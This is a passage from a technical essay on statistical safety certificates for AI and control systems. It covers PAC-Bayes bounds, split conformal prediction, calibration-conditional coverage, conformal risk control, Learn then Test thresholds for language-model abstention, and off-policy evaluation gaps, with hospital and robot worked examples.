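where KL measures the distance between the two distributions and kl measures the distance between two failure rates in the same way. If the delivery robot's 10 collisions in 1,000 runs came from such a randomised policy, the upper limit would be 2.7% with the posterior equal to the prior and 3.4% with a KL of 5. The exact binomial limit was 1.7%, but it does not allow the company to adjust the policy using the same runs.

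*PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) computes such a bound repeatedly during training and uses it to guide exploration. It reports informative certificates on several simulated control tasks, where earlier PAC-Bayes bounds were vacuous for long horizons. The bound depends on the mixing time, roughly the number of steps before the starting situation stops mattering. The mixing time depends on both the environment and the policy that collected the data. The user has to assume a value for it, and the certificate is only as reliable as that assumption. The guarantee covers the randomised policy, not any single network drawn from it.

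In *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025) train a policy, then run it for a small number of new episodes. They divide the results into parts and build the bound in stages, so that each part provides a better prior for the next. On simulated walking and running tasks, adding stages made the certificates much tighter, and more skilled policies had tighter certificates. Tasdighi and colleagues consider them tight enough for practical use. A robot maker with a test track could follow this procedure, but a hospital would have to treat patients with the new policy before it had the certificate.

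## Conformal prediction and the single calibration set

The certificates so far describe a policy's average result. Conformal prediction limits error on individual outputs by giving sets of answers that contain the true one at a chosen rate. It does not require an accurate model or knowledge of how the data are distributed, and its best-known guarantee holds for a calibration set of any size, even ten cases. But that guarantee is an average over calibration sets, and most users calibrate only once.

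### The split conformal algorithm

Suppose a hospital has a model that identifies the type of tissue in a microscope image. The hospital wants sets of possible types that contain the right one at least 90% of the time, so α is 0.10. Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version, has four steps.

1. Train the model on one part of the labelled images and keep the other n images as the calibration set.
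2. Give each calibration image a score that is higher when the model is more wrong. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model gave to the true tissue type.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If k is larger than n, set q to infinity.
4. For a new image, include every tissue type whose score would be at most q.

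With 100 calibration images, k is 91. If the 91st smallest score is 0.80, the set for a new image includes every type to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.20. If the model gives normal tissue a probability of 0.55 and cancer-associated tissue 0.30, the set contains only those two types. For a model that predicts a number, the usual score is the absolute error, and the set is the interval from q below the prediction to q above it.

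### Why coverage is right on average

The proof assumes only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. The model did not train on any of these cases, so their scores are exchangeable too.

With 100 calibration images and one new image there are 101 scores. If no two are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 101. The set contains the true tissue type exactly when the new score is no higher than the 91st smallest calibration score, which happens when its rank is 91 or lower. The probability of that is 91/101, or 90.1%. In general,

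probability that the set contains the true answer = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

Ties can only raise this probability. Without ties, it exceeds 1 − α by less than 1/(n + 1), because k is rounded up by less than one. The formula uses n + 1 instead of n because the new case is ranked along with the n calibration cases. Using n would select the 90th smallest score instead of the 91st and give a probability of 90/101, or 89.1%.

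The proof does not depend on the model's accuracy. A bad model gets the same coverage with larger sets. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* points out that if the scores are random noise, each set is a random selection of labels, large enough to contain the right one at the promised rate.

However, the calibration cases must not influence the choice of model. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a forthcoming textbook (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026), includes an exercise on why the guarantee fails if someone calibrates two models and keeps the one with the lower error on the calibration set. The chosen model's results on those cases are partly luck, as with a policy picked from a log.

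### The coverage from one calibration set

The 90.1% is a probability over the draw of both the calibration set and the new image. Once the hospital has calibrated, q is fixed, and so is the share of future prediction sets that contain the right answer. That share may be above or below 90%.

If the scores are continuous and the cases independent, the distribution of that number is known exactly. For each calibration score, the share of the population with a lower score is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the model or the data. The hospital's coverage is this share for the k-th smallest score, so it behaves like the k-th smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1. It therefore follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. Its average is k/(n + 1), as in the proof, and its spread shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

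With ten calibration cases and a 90% target, k is 10, so the threshold is the highest score. Coverage falls below 85% only if all ten scores are among the lowest 85% of the population. The probability of that is 0.85 to the tenth power, or 19.7%.

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, measured the same quantity on images of colon tissue. They trained a classifier for nine tissue types on 10,000 images. They then drew many small calibration sets from one part of the remaining images and measured the coverage each set produced on the other part. With ten images in each calibration set, 19% of the sets produced coverage below 85%, although the average was above 90%.

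The theory predicts the close match with 19.7%, since the formula does not depend on the tissue or the neural network. Any model with continuous scores would give about the same result. The study drew its calibration and evaluation images from the same collection, so it measured only the variation from random sampling. Results could be worse at a hospital whose slides look different.

The table gives the corresponding figures for larger calibration sets, all with a 90% target. The last column shows the coverage that 95% of calibrations reach or exceed.

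| Calibration cases | Score used as threshold | Chance of coverage below 85% | Coverage reached by 95% of calibrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10th smallest | 19.7% | 74.1% |
| 50 | 46th | 11.2% | 82.6% |
| 200 | 181st | 1.5% | 86.4% |
| 1,000 | 901st | under 0.001% | 88.4% |

Kladny and colleagues report that the shortfall disappears at 200 cases. By the formula, about one calibration in 67 would still fall below 85%.

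A larger calibration set makes a shortfall in coverage smaller but no less likely. The chance of coverage below 90% is 35% with 10 cases, 43% with 50 and 47% with 200, and it approaches 50% as the set grows. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) gives similar figures for 100 cases, with about 46% of calibrations falling below 90% coverage and about 10% falling below 86%. *A Gentle Introduction* recommends about 1,000 cases for most purposes, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92%.

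An older experiment shows the variation on real data with a calibration set of about that size. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, calibrated a spam filter on 999 messages with a target error rate of 5%. Over eight random splits of the data, the error rate on 1,000 test messages ranged from 4.1% to 7.7%. In theory, the true error rate is at or below about 6.2% for 95% of calibrations, and chance differences between the test sets add to the spread.

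The average guarantee would suit an organisation that calibrates many times. If 100 hospitals each calibrated the same model on ten patients from the same population, their coverage would average about 91%. But about 20 of the hospitals would have coverage below 85%, and they would keep that coverage for every later patient until they recalibrated.

### A stricter threshold

The 90.1% above is a marginal guarantee, because it averages over calibration sets. Under a calibration-conditional guarantee, coverage for future cases is at least 1 − α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. The hospital can get this guarantee from the same algorithm by choosing a higher k.

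Call a case hard if its score is among the highest 10% in the population. Coverage falls below 90% when the threshold lies below all the hard scores, so that at least k of the n calibration cases are not hard. In other words, at most n − k of them are hard. The number of hard cases in the calibration set has a binomial distribution, so the hospital needs the smallest k for which

Σ (from j = 0 to n − k) C(n, j) · α^j · (1 − α)^(n − j) ≤ δ

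This is the same exact binomial calculation as for the delivery robot, except that it counts calibration cases above the threshold instead of collisions. Here the data also determine the threshold, but the guarantee still holds because k depends only on n, α and δ. The electricity company that set its capacity to the highest demand in 1,000 days used the same rule with k = n.

The highest finite threshold available is the largest calibration score, which corresponds to k = n. The condition then becomes (1 − α)^n ≤ δ, the same as for a robot with no collisions, so 90% coverage with 95% confidence takes at least 29 cases. The marginal guarantee takes only nine. A hospital with nine to 28 cases can therefore claim 90% coverage on average, but it cannot claim 90% with 95% confidence unless its prediction sets include every possible answer. For 99% coverage, the minimums are 299 cases with 95%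 confidence and 99 for the marginal guarantee.

Above the minimum, the cost falls quickly as the calibration set grows.

| Calibration cases | Threshold for 90% on average | Threshold for 90% with 95% confidence | Average coverage with the stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 27th smallest | 29th smallest | 96.7% |
| 50 | 46th | 49th | 96.1% |
| 100 | 91st | 96th | 95.0% |
| 200 | 181st | 188th | 93.5% |
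| 1,000 | 901st | 916th | 91.5% |

The extra coverage makes the sets larger. If a model's errors follow a bell curve, the stricter threshold widens its intervals by about 19% with 100 cases and about 5% with 1,000. Errors with a longer tail would widen them more. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues note that users can check only afterwards whether the intervals are narrow enough to be useful. If they are not, users can accept a lower minimum coverage or less confidence.

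Vovk also gives a simpler rule based on Hoeffding's inequality, which Lindemann and colleagues recommend for autonomous systems. It runs the ordinary algorithm with α reduced by √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)), but it is wasteful. For 90% coverage with 95% confidence, it needs at least 170 cases to produce a finite threshold, and with 1,000 cases it picks the 940th smallest score instead of the 916th.

Software can do the exact calculation instantly, and Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues provide a program for it. Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, calls the same adjustment the Small-Sample Beta Correction. The calculation can also be run in reverse to decide how much data to collect. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses the Beta distribution to choose the number of calibration runs before bounding the states that a control system can reach. A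 hospital that has already calibrated in the ordinary way can still work out the coverage it can claim. With 50 calibration cases, that is at least 82.6% with 95% confidence.

### What the stricter guarantee assumes

The marginal guarantee needs only exchangeability, but the calibration-conditional one needs independent cases from a single distribution. As an extreme example, suppose a closed trial has 1,001 patients and the hospital picks 1,000 of them at random for calibration. The cases are exchangeable, but the prediction set for the one remaining patient either contains the truth or does not, so coverage after calibration is either 100% or zero. Even with the stricter threshold, there is an 8.5% chance that it is zero, which is more than the 5% that δ allows.

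Dependence is more likely to arise because many images come from the same patient, just as the delivery robot makes repeated runs on the same routes. Coverage can then vary much more than the tables show. Neither table applies unchanged when the calibration cases are dependent or the deployed system meets a different population. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) studies how far coverage can depart from the Beta distribution in those situations.

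The stricter guarantee also depends on keeping the calibration data out of training. Full conformal prediction, an older version, uses all the data for both training and calibration by refitting the model with each candidate answer for the new case. Its marginal guarantee is the same, but Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, when the inputs are continuous, some scores give zero coverage on a share of datasets that is close to α or higher when the dataset is large. With α at 0.10, a method could reach its 90% average by always being right for nine users in every ten and always wrong for the other one.

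### Whether the theorem or its reading is at fault

Kladny and colleagues do not dispute the marginal theorem, but they object when people cite it to justify small calibration sets in medicine, where data are scarce. The theorem holds for calibration sets of any size, though the coverage it guarantees is an average over many such sets. That average describes a hospital's long-run results only if the hospital keeps recalibrating on fresh data, which is rarely practical. They warn that citing the theorem to justify small sets could create "an unjustified sense of safety" and lead to harm.

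Statisticians can reply that they have long known about the problem. Vovk published the calibration-conditional guarantee in 2012 and showed that it follows from work on tolerance regions, which began with a 1941 paper by Samuel Wilks. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (Hulsman, 2022) develops that connection. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) restates Vovk's result that the coverage of split conformal prediction rarely falls far below its target when the calibration set is large. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026) describes the emphasis on this kind of guarantee as standard in the field, and *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) calls it an increasingly popular line of work.

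The reply is right about the mathematics, but it does not show that users choose the right guarantee. Lindemann and colleagues wrote their survey for engineers who build safety-critical systems. They explain both guarantees, then use the marginal one throughout, adding that readers can modify every algorithm to provide the other. An engineer who copies an algorithm without making that change gets the weaker guarantee. The change is small, so I think a safety claim based on one calibration set should use the stricter threshold by default.

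Kladny and colleagues are less convincing when they say that calibration-conditional guarantees become useful only with very large calibration sets. With 200 cases, the hospital can promise 90% coverage with 95% confidence by setting the threshold at the 188th smallest score instead of the 181st. Two hundred cases is not a very large dataset, though it may be too many for a rare disease. Their pessimism is justified with ten cases, because no finite threshold can give that guarantee. They also exempt some newer methods from their criticism, including Learn then Test, which builds δ into the choice of threshold.

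Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, raise the more basic objection that even a calibration-conditional guarantee does not give a probability that applies to the data the hospital actually has. To get one, they randomly weight the observed losses and one extra loss set at the worst possible value, and use the weighted sum as a cautious estimate of the true average loss.

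For coverage, where each loss is 0 or 1, this produces the same Beta distribution. A hospital that asks for a 95% probability of at least 90% coverage therefore gets the same threshold and the same minimum of 29 cases. It can then say that its own system has at least a 95% probability of meeting the target, which it could not say under the usual interpretation. But it must assume that it learns nothing from seeing the losses about where they rank in the population. Someone who already knew what losses to expect might not accept that assumption.

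### What coverage means for safety

Coverage doesn't measure how serious a miss is, so leaving a tumour out of the prediction set counts the same as leaving out a harmless tissue type. Coverage averaged over all patients can also hide much lower coverage in some groups.

Nor does coverage determine how often a system gives a confident wrong answer. Zwart studies this for models that choose between two labels, where a set can contain one label, both or neither. Suppose three systems each handle 1,000 patients with 90% coverage:

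| Result | Always gives one label | Often gives both labels | Leaves doubtful cases blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label, correct | 900 | 400 | 900 |
| One label, wrong | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Both labels | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| No label | 0 | 0 | 100 |

If doctors act on single labels and review everything else, they act on a wrong label one time in ten with the first system, one time in five with the system that often gives both labels, and never with the system that leaves doubtful cases blank. The last two systems also require 500 and 100 reviews respectively, which the hospital could not predict from a coverage certificate.

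Zwart solves this by fixing the thresholds first and then counting these results on a separate audit set. Because the system no longer changes, the exact binomial bound applies to any rate that the hospital named in advance. If an audit of 500 patients finds ten wrong single labels, the rate of such errors is at most 3.4% of all patients, with 95% confidence. Reusing the calibration cases for this count would be invalid because they determined the thresholds.

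Coverage can translate into safety if the system treats every answer in the set as possible. In an example by Lindemann and colleagues, a simulated robot has to pass within 0.6 units of two locations with a probability of at least 95%, but it knows the locations only through noisy sensors. The score for each calibration case is the larger of the two sensor errors, and these scores determine an error limit C. The planner makes the robot pass within 0.6 − C of both sensed positions. Whenever neither sensor error exceeds C, the robot passes close enough to the true locations, so 95% coverage means it succeeds with a probability of at least 95%.

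Scoring the two errors together matters because, with a separate 95% limit for each location, at least one error could exceed its limit up to 10% of the time. Lindemann and colleagues repeated the calibration 500 times for each of three calibration sizes, and the sensor errors stayed within the limit in 94.7% to 96.3% of trials. Those figures average over calibration sets, so a robot calibrated once would still need the stricter threshold. If the sensors are so noisy that C exceeds 0.6, the planner has no acceptable route, however good the coverage is.

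## Thresholds with a controlled error rate

Besides coverage, calibration can control a loss that reflects how bad a miss is. A hospital could set the loss at 1 when a prediction set leaves out a cancerous tissue type and at 0.01 when it leaves out a harmless one. If the model outlines tumours, the loss could be the share of the tumour the outline misses. The loss only needs a known maximum. The hospital then looks for a threshold that keeps the average loss at or below α.

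Conformal risk control gives a marginal guarantee on this loss, which means it bounds the average loss over both calibration sets and test points. Risk-controlling prediction sets and Learn then Test give a calibration-conditional guarantee, which bounds the expected loss of the threshold chosen from the actual calibration set, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of that set.

### Expected loss and high-probability limits

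Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend split conformal prediction to any bounded loss that never rises as the threshold becomes more cautious. Their rule picks the least cautious threshold for which

(total loss on the calibration set + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where B is the largest possible loss. With 1,000 calibration cases, B = 1 and α = 0.10, the observed average loss can be at most 9.91%. If the loss only records whether the set misses the right answer, this rule gives the same threshold as split conformal prediction.

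The proof starts with a hypothetical case in which the hospital already knows the new patient's loss at every threshold. The hospital could then pick the least cautious threshold at which all n + 1 losses average at most α. Since the cases are exchangeable, the new patient is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so the expected loss at that threshold is at most α. In practice the hospital doesn't know the new patient's loss, so it uses the largest possible loss, B, instead. The resulting threshold is at least as cautious as the hypothetical one, and extra caution cannot raise the loss, so the expected loss is still at most α.

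Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on images of gut polyps, with α set to 0.10 and the loss defined as the share of polyp pixels that the model missed. Over 1,000 random splits, each with 1,000 calibration images, the loss averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the losses followed a bell curve, about 45% of the splits had a measured loss above 10%. Part of the spread comes from the small test sets of 781 images. But a marginal guarantee also allows losses above α on individual splits, as *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) points out for the same kind of bound.

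*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* provides the stronger guarantee. The hospital computes an upper limit on the average loss at each threshold, using any valid bound with error probability δ. It starts at the most cautious threshold and relaxes it for as long as the upper limit stays below α. Only one of these limits has to be right, the one at the point where the true loss reaches α. The true loss can only rise as the threshold is relaxed, so the hospital can exceed α only by going past that point. This happens only if the upper limit there is too low, which has a probability of at most δ.

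If the loss only records whether the set misses the right answer, the exact binomial bound gives the same threshold as the stricter version of conformal prediction. For partial losses, *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* recommends a betting bound.

### When a stricter threshold raises the error rate

Both proofs work only if the loss never rises as the system becomes more cautious. That condition can fail for a system that either answers or abstains, if the loss is the error rate among the answers it gives. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to find the prescribed drug in clinical notes, and each answer comes with a confidence score. If 8 of the 100 most confident answers are wrong, and 3 of those errors are in the top 20, then raising the threshold to keep only the top 20 increases the error rate from 8% to 15%.

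Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for some losses that don't always decrease as the threshold gets stricter, conformal risk control leaves the expected loss close to its maximum whatever α is. They restore the guarantee by replacing the loss at each threshold with the highest loss at that threshold or any stricter one, but this works well only if the original loss was already close to monotone.

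The repair does not work at all for the error rate among answers. With α = 0.10, the hospital can add 0.9 for each wrong answer given, subtract 0.1 for each right one, and count withheld answers as 0. The total is at or below zero exactly when at most 10% of the answers are wrong. After the repair, a right answer counts as 0 instead of −0.1, because a stricter threshold would have withheld it. The total can then never be negative, so no threshold passes the rule.

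An earlier method kept the original totals and chose the most generous threshold whose total was low enough. This search favours thresholds that look good by chance. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) construct an example with independent cases in which this search exceeds the limit. Their method starts from a threshold that has passed a test on separate data and relaxes it by a limited number of cases. It draws on *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026), which shows that the essential condition is stability, meaning roughly that one more calibration case would hardly change the resulting loss. The limit still holds only on average over calibration sets. On three question-answering benchmarks, the method answered more questions than the starting threshold, but it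 was conservative when that threshold had little margin.

### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, however the loss changes with the threshold. It tests the hypothesis that a threshold's error rate exceeds α, and certifies the threshold only if the data reject it. In the version called fixed-sequence testing, the hospital follows four steps.

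1. List the thresholds in a fixed order before looking at the calibration labels, usually from strictest to loosest.
2. Compute an upper limit on the error rate at the first threshold, with error probability δ.
3. If the limit is at most α, certify the threshold and test the next one in the same way.
4. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed. If none passed, refuse to deploy.

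Here is how this might go with 500 labelled notes, α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05.

| Minimum confidence | Answers given | Wrong answers | Upper limit on error rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 2 | 6.2% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 180 | 7 | 7.2% | Pass |
| 0.85 | 250 | 14 | 8.6% | Pass |
| 0.80 | 310 | 25 | 11.1% | Fail, stop |
| 0.75 | 400 | 28 | 9.5% | Not tested |

The hospital sets the minimum confidence at 0.85, and the model answers half of the notes. The upper limits come from the exact binomial bound, where n is the number of answers.

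Testing five thresholds does not raise the probability of a false certificate above δ, because the scan stops at the first failure. Suppose that 0.80 is the first threshold on the list whose true error rate exceeds 10%. The scan can certify a bad threshold only if 0.80 passes, which happens only if the upper limit there is too low. The probability of that is at most 5%, and later thresholds cannot add to it, however many there are. The hospital does not need to know which threshold is the first bad one, and the true error rate can rise and fall along the list.

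The argument depends on stopping at the first failure. In the table, 0.75 would have passed by itself, but if the hospital tested every threshold and took the loosest one that passed, each bad threshold would have its own chance of passing by mistake. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of thresholds, so they can be tested in any order. With a grid of 200 thresholds, each test would have an error probability of 0.00025, and every row of the table would fail.

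Once the scan ends, the guarantee covers all the certified thresholds at once, so the hospital can use the same data to choose among them. The hospital can also set several limits, such as one on wrong drugs and one on wrong doses. A threshold then passes only if it meets every limit, and this needs no further correction.

The order of the tests cannot make the guarantee invalid, but a poor starting point can make it useless. Very strict thresholds leave few answers, and at α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05 the exact bound needs at least 29 answers, even if none is wrong. A scan that starts at a threshold with only 20 answers will therefore stop at once, however good the model is. When Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on image classification with α = 0.15 and δ = 0.10, they skipped thresholds with fewer than 25 answers. At those settings, 15 answers without a mistake are enough. They also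 allow the scan to start at several points, as long as it divides δ among them.

Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, compared two ways of choosing a threshold for seven small open-weight language models solving school maths problems. Each model had only 67 to 158 calibration problems. The standard method used a Bonferroni correction for up to 20 thresholds, so at α = δ = 0.10 it needed at least 51 answers, all correct, to certify a threshold, compared with 22 for a single test. Balaji replaced this with a fixed-sequence scan that started at a threshold where a pass was possible. With the limit set at three quarters of each model's overall error rate, the scan raised the average share of problems answered from 5% to 16% and the share of calibration sets that received a certificate from 10% to 28%.

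### The abstention floor

A system that makes too many mistakes cannot meet a strict limit without withholding some of its answers, and simple arithmetic gives the minimum. Let μ be the base error rate, the share of answers that would be wrong if the system answered everything, and let p be the share that it does answer. To meet the limit, wrong answers among those it gives can make up at most αp of all cases. Wrong answers among those it withholds can make up at most 1 − p, which happens when every withheld answer is wrong. Therefore

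μ ≤ αp + (1 − p)

and rearranging gives

share withheld = 1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

With μ = 0.24 and α = 0.10, the system must withhold at least 15.6% of its answers. Out of 1,000 answers, 240 are wrong, and withholding 156 of those leaves 84 wrong answers among 844, just under 10%. A tighter inequality or a larger calibration set cannot lower this minimum.

The system can withhold the minimum share of answers only if its confidence score ranks wrong answers below right ones almost perfectly. If the threshold withholds wrong answers at twice the rate of right ones, the system has to withhold 49% of its answers. If the score is unrelated to correctness, the error rate stays at 24% at every threshold, so the system has to withhold every answer.

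The floor is most useful as a check before calibration. A hospital that knows its model's base error rate can see whether the limit would force it to withhold more answers than its staff can review.

### What 716 settings show

Kotte tested how often language models can pass this kind of certification, using six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and eight datasets. The tasks were finding names in text, answering questions, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and extracting fields from documents into JSON, a standard data format. Each combination of model, dataset, confidence score and risk limit counts as one setting, for a total of 716 settings. The risk limits were 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, and δ was 0.10. Kotte calls the method conformal risk control, but it is a fixed-sequence scan with a 1 − δ guarantee.

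| Task | Settings | Certified with Hoeffding | Certified with empirical Bernstein | Certified with betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON extraction | 88 | 47 | 65 | 72 |
| Finding names | 324 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Question answering | 160 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Multiple choice | 144 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All | 716 | 51 | 72 | 80 |

Whether a setting was certified depended far more on the task than on the bound. The betting bound certified 82% of the JSON extraction settings but only 1.3% of the others. The average base error was 3% on the JSON dataset and between 33% and 80% on the rest. At limits of 5% and 10%, none of the three bounds certified anything outside JSON extraction. Loosening the limit helped more than changing the bound, though not by much. At a limit of 40%, the best bound certified 28% of the name-finding settings, 13% of the question-answering settings and 19% of the multiple-choice settings.

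The choice of bound matters when a system is good enough but data are scarce. At a 5% limit, the form of Hoeffding's inequality that Kotte uses requires at least 600 answers even if none is wrong. The JSON calibration set had only 360 cases, so this bound certified none of the 22 JSON settings at that limit, while the betting bound certified 12. A fourth bound, combining a tighter form of Hoeffding's inequality with one based on the binomial distribution, certified 94 of the 716 settings in all.

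The abstention floor explains only some of the refusals on the harder tasks, though Kotte names it as the main cause. The largest model had an average error of 24% when finding names in news text, so the floor at a 10% limit would still have allowed it to give as many as 84% of its answers. Its confidence scores were a bigger obstacle. Kotte tested this model with only two scores, and on this dataset both averaged about 0.54 across models, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means ranking every wrong answer below every right one. The scan could also start with as few as 20 answers, while Hoeffding's inequality needs 150 without a mistake at a 10% limit, so some settings may have failed because the scan started with too few answers.

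Later work supports the emphasis on scores. Balaji tested two alternatives to the exact binomial bound on 21 combinations of model and score, and neither let the model answer more problems in any of them. But a score computed from the model's internal activations allowed about two to three times as many answers as the scores people can interpret. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used Learn then Test with a score for whether a question can be answered at all. That score barely separated right answers from wrong ones, and the method could not certify a wrong-answer rate below 31% for any model.

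A team whose system fails certification should therefore try to improve the model or its confidence score before looking for a tighter inequality. Combining the existing scores is unlikely to be enough, since in Kotte's tests a combined score never certified a setting where every individual score had failed. Better models help directly, as the average error of the study's Qwen models when finding names in news text fell from 42% at 3 billion parameters to 24% at 72 billion. All six models in the study are well behind the best current ones, so their low pass rates on the harder tasks do not show a limit on language models in general.

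### How often certified settings failed

No certified setting exceeded its limit on Kotte's test data. Over five random splits, Hoeffding's inequality produced one failure among 261 certificates, empirical Bernstein one among 361 and betting one among 409. All three failures came from the same setting. This is far fewer than δ = 0.10 allows, but the certificates are not independent tests, because the splits reuse the same data and many settings share the same answers.

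The results are more reassuring than the guarantee. With δ = 0.10, the guarantee allows an average of up to about 72 false certificates across the 716 settings. The three bounds produced only 51 to 80 certificates, so nearly all of them could have been false without violating the guarantee.

Balaji explains that the error probability δ applies to all attempts, including those that end in refusal and so cannot produce a false certificate. If a method issues a certificate with probability P, the chance that an issued certificate is false can therefore be as high as δ/P. In one of Balaji's simulations, the method issued a certificate for only 0.4% of calibration sets, and 69% of those certificates were false, though most of the false ones exceeded the limit only slightly. A developer who reports a certificate should also report how often the same procedure is expected to refuse.

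### Thresholds moved to harder data

Kotte also set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, moving from news text to social media or Wikipedia for name-finding, and from trivia to Google searches for question answering. The error rate exceeded a 10% limit in 14 of the 16 transfers, and the other two gave almost no answers. A method that adjusts the threshold after each observed outcome also exceeded the limit in 14 transfers, at all seven adjustment speeds Kotte tried. Base error rates on the new datasets were between 40% and 84%, so any method that met the limit would have had to withhold at least a third of the answers.

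These transfers are weak evidence about certificates, because no name-finding or question-answering setting had passed at a 10% limit on its original dataset, so the thresholds seem never to have been certified. Balaji's larger comparison shows more clearly when a threshold stops working. The error rate exceeded the limit in 40 of 45 transfers to a harder task and in none of 27 transfers to an easier one. Certification still gave some protection in *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), where certified abstention rules exceeded a 10% limit in 3 to 6 of 27 tests on changed data, depending on the model and the rule. Ordinary conformal prediction sets, which control coverage rather than the error rate among answers, exceeded it in 14 tests with one model and 9 with the other.

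In many deployments, operators learn whether an answer was right only if the system gives it. Kotte's last result is that, with such limited feedback, no method that ever answers can guarantee that the observed error rate stays within α if the data can change arbitrarily. The proof supposes that the first answer given is wrong, which makes the error rate 100%. Kotte's solution is to check withheld answers too.

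The proof does not support that conclusion, because it never uses the restriction on feedback. Any system has to decide whether to answer before it sees the outcome, so a wrong first answer also defeats a system whose operators check everything. Kotte's own method with full feedback does have a guarantee, but for a different quantity, the average expected error so far at each fixed threshold. The method stayed within the limit in all 16 transfers by withholding almost every answer. On JSON extraction, which the model could do well, the method released 65% of the model's answers at a 10% limit, and none were wrong.

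The hospital can still benefit from checking a sample of the notes that its model declined to answer, because the check can show whether a looser threshold would be safe before any patient's treatment depends on it.

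## Situations and actions missing from the data

Staff can check the answers that a language model withheld, but nobody can observe how patients would have fared on a drug they never took. If a new policy depends on outcomes that nobody can observe, its safety certificate can be false on every possible dataset even though the arithmetic is correct.

Suppose the hospital's drug trial left out patients with kidney disease, who make up 5% of the hospital's patients. The hospital gave them all the usual drug and flipped a fair coin to choose between the usual drug and the new one for everyone else. It now wants to give the new drug to kidney patients and change nothing else. Its 1,000 patient records include 50 kidney patients, and none of the 1,000 patients had a serious complication. But the new drug would cause a serious complication in every kidney patient, so the proposed policy has a true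 complication rate of 5%.

To judge the policy, the hospital multiplies each patient's cost (1 for a complication, 0 otherwise) by the importance weight. The 50 kidney patients have a weight of 0, because the policy would never give them the usual drug. The other 950 patients have a weight of 1, because the policy would treat them as before. Every weighted cost is therefore 0, as in the delivery robot's 1,000 clean runs, so the empirical Bernstein upper limit at δ = 0.05 is again 0.86%.

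No log from this trial can contain a kidney patient on the new drug, so the certificate is false every time, rather than the 5% of the time that sampling error allows. With 100,000 records, the limit would fall to 0.009%, but the true rate would still be 5%. A tighter inequality would also move the limit further below the true rate, since the exact binomial limit for 1,000 records is 0.30%.

If the trial had given the new drug to a random 1% of kidney patients, each of those patients would have a weight of 100. The bound has to allow for weights that large even if none of the 50 kidney patients happened to get the drug, so the same 1,000 zeros would give an upper limit of 86%, which is true but too high to be useful. With a probability of zero instead of 1%, the largest possible weight is 1 and the limit is a hundred times tighter, even though the trial can no longer produce any evidence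 about the drug in kidney patients.

Gaps like this are common. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, note that a recommender system with a large catalogue may show only a small percentage of it, and that operators tend to avoid actions they expect to go badly. The missing actions are therefore likely to be worse than the logged ones. *Where the Data End and the Mechanism Begins* (2026) gives a medical example in which patients who lose a lot of weight early and have no side effects may almost never stop treatment at six months, so the records have little or no data on stopping for a common type of patient. A system without any randomness leaves even larger gaps. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) gives the example of a system that always shows three items in the same order, which leaves five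 of the six possible orders without data.

### Why a bound on success survives

For a single decision, the weighted average has this expected value:

true average − average over situations of Σ (unlogged actions a) π(a|s) · outcome(s, a)

Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the bias is exactly this missing part. If outcomes cannot be negative, the expected value of the weighted average is at most the true average. A lower bound on that expected value is therefore also a lower bound on the true average, but an upper bound on it may be below the true average.

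The hospital gets a valid limit on harm if it weights successes instead of complications. The 950 other patients contribute 1 each and the kidney patients contribute 0, for an average of 0.95. The empirical Bernstein lower limit on the success rate is 92.3%, so the complication rate is at most 7.7%. Weighting complications in the same records gives an invalid limit of 0.86%. The limits differ because weighting counts every unlogged action as a zero, which means "no harm" when the hospital weights complications and "no success" when it weights successes.

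This caution has a price. If the new drug were perfectly safe for kidney patients, the hospital would still get 92.3%.

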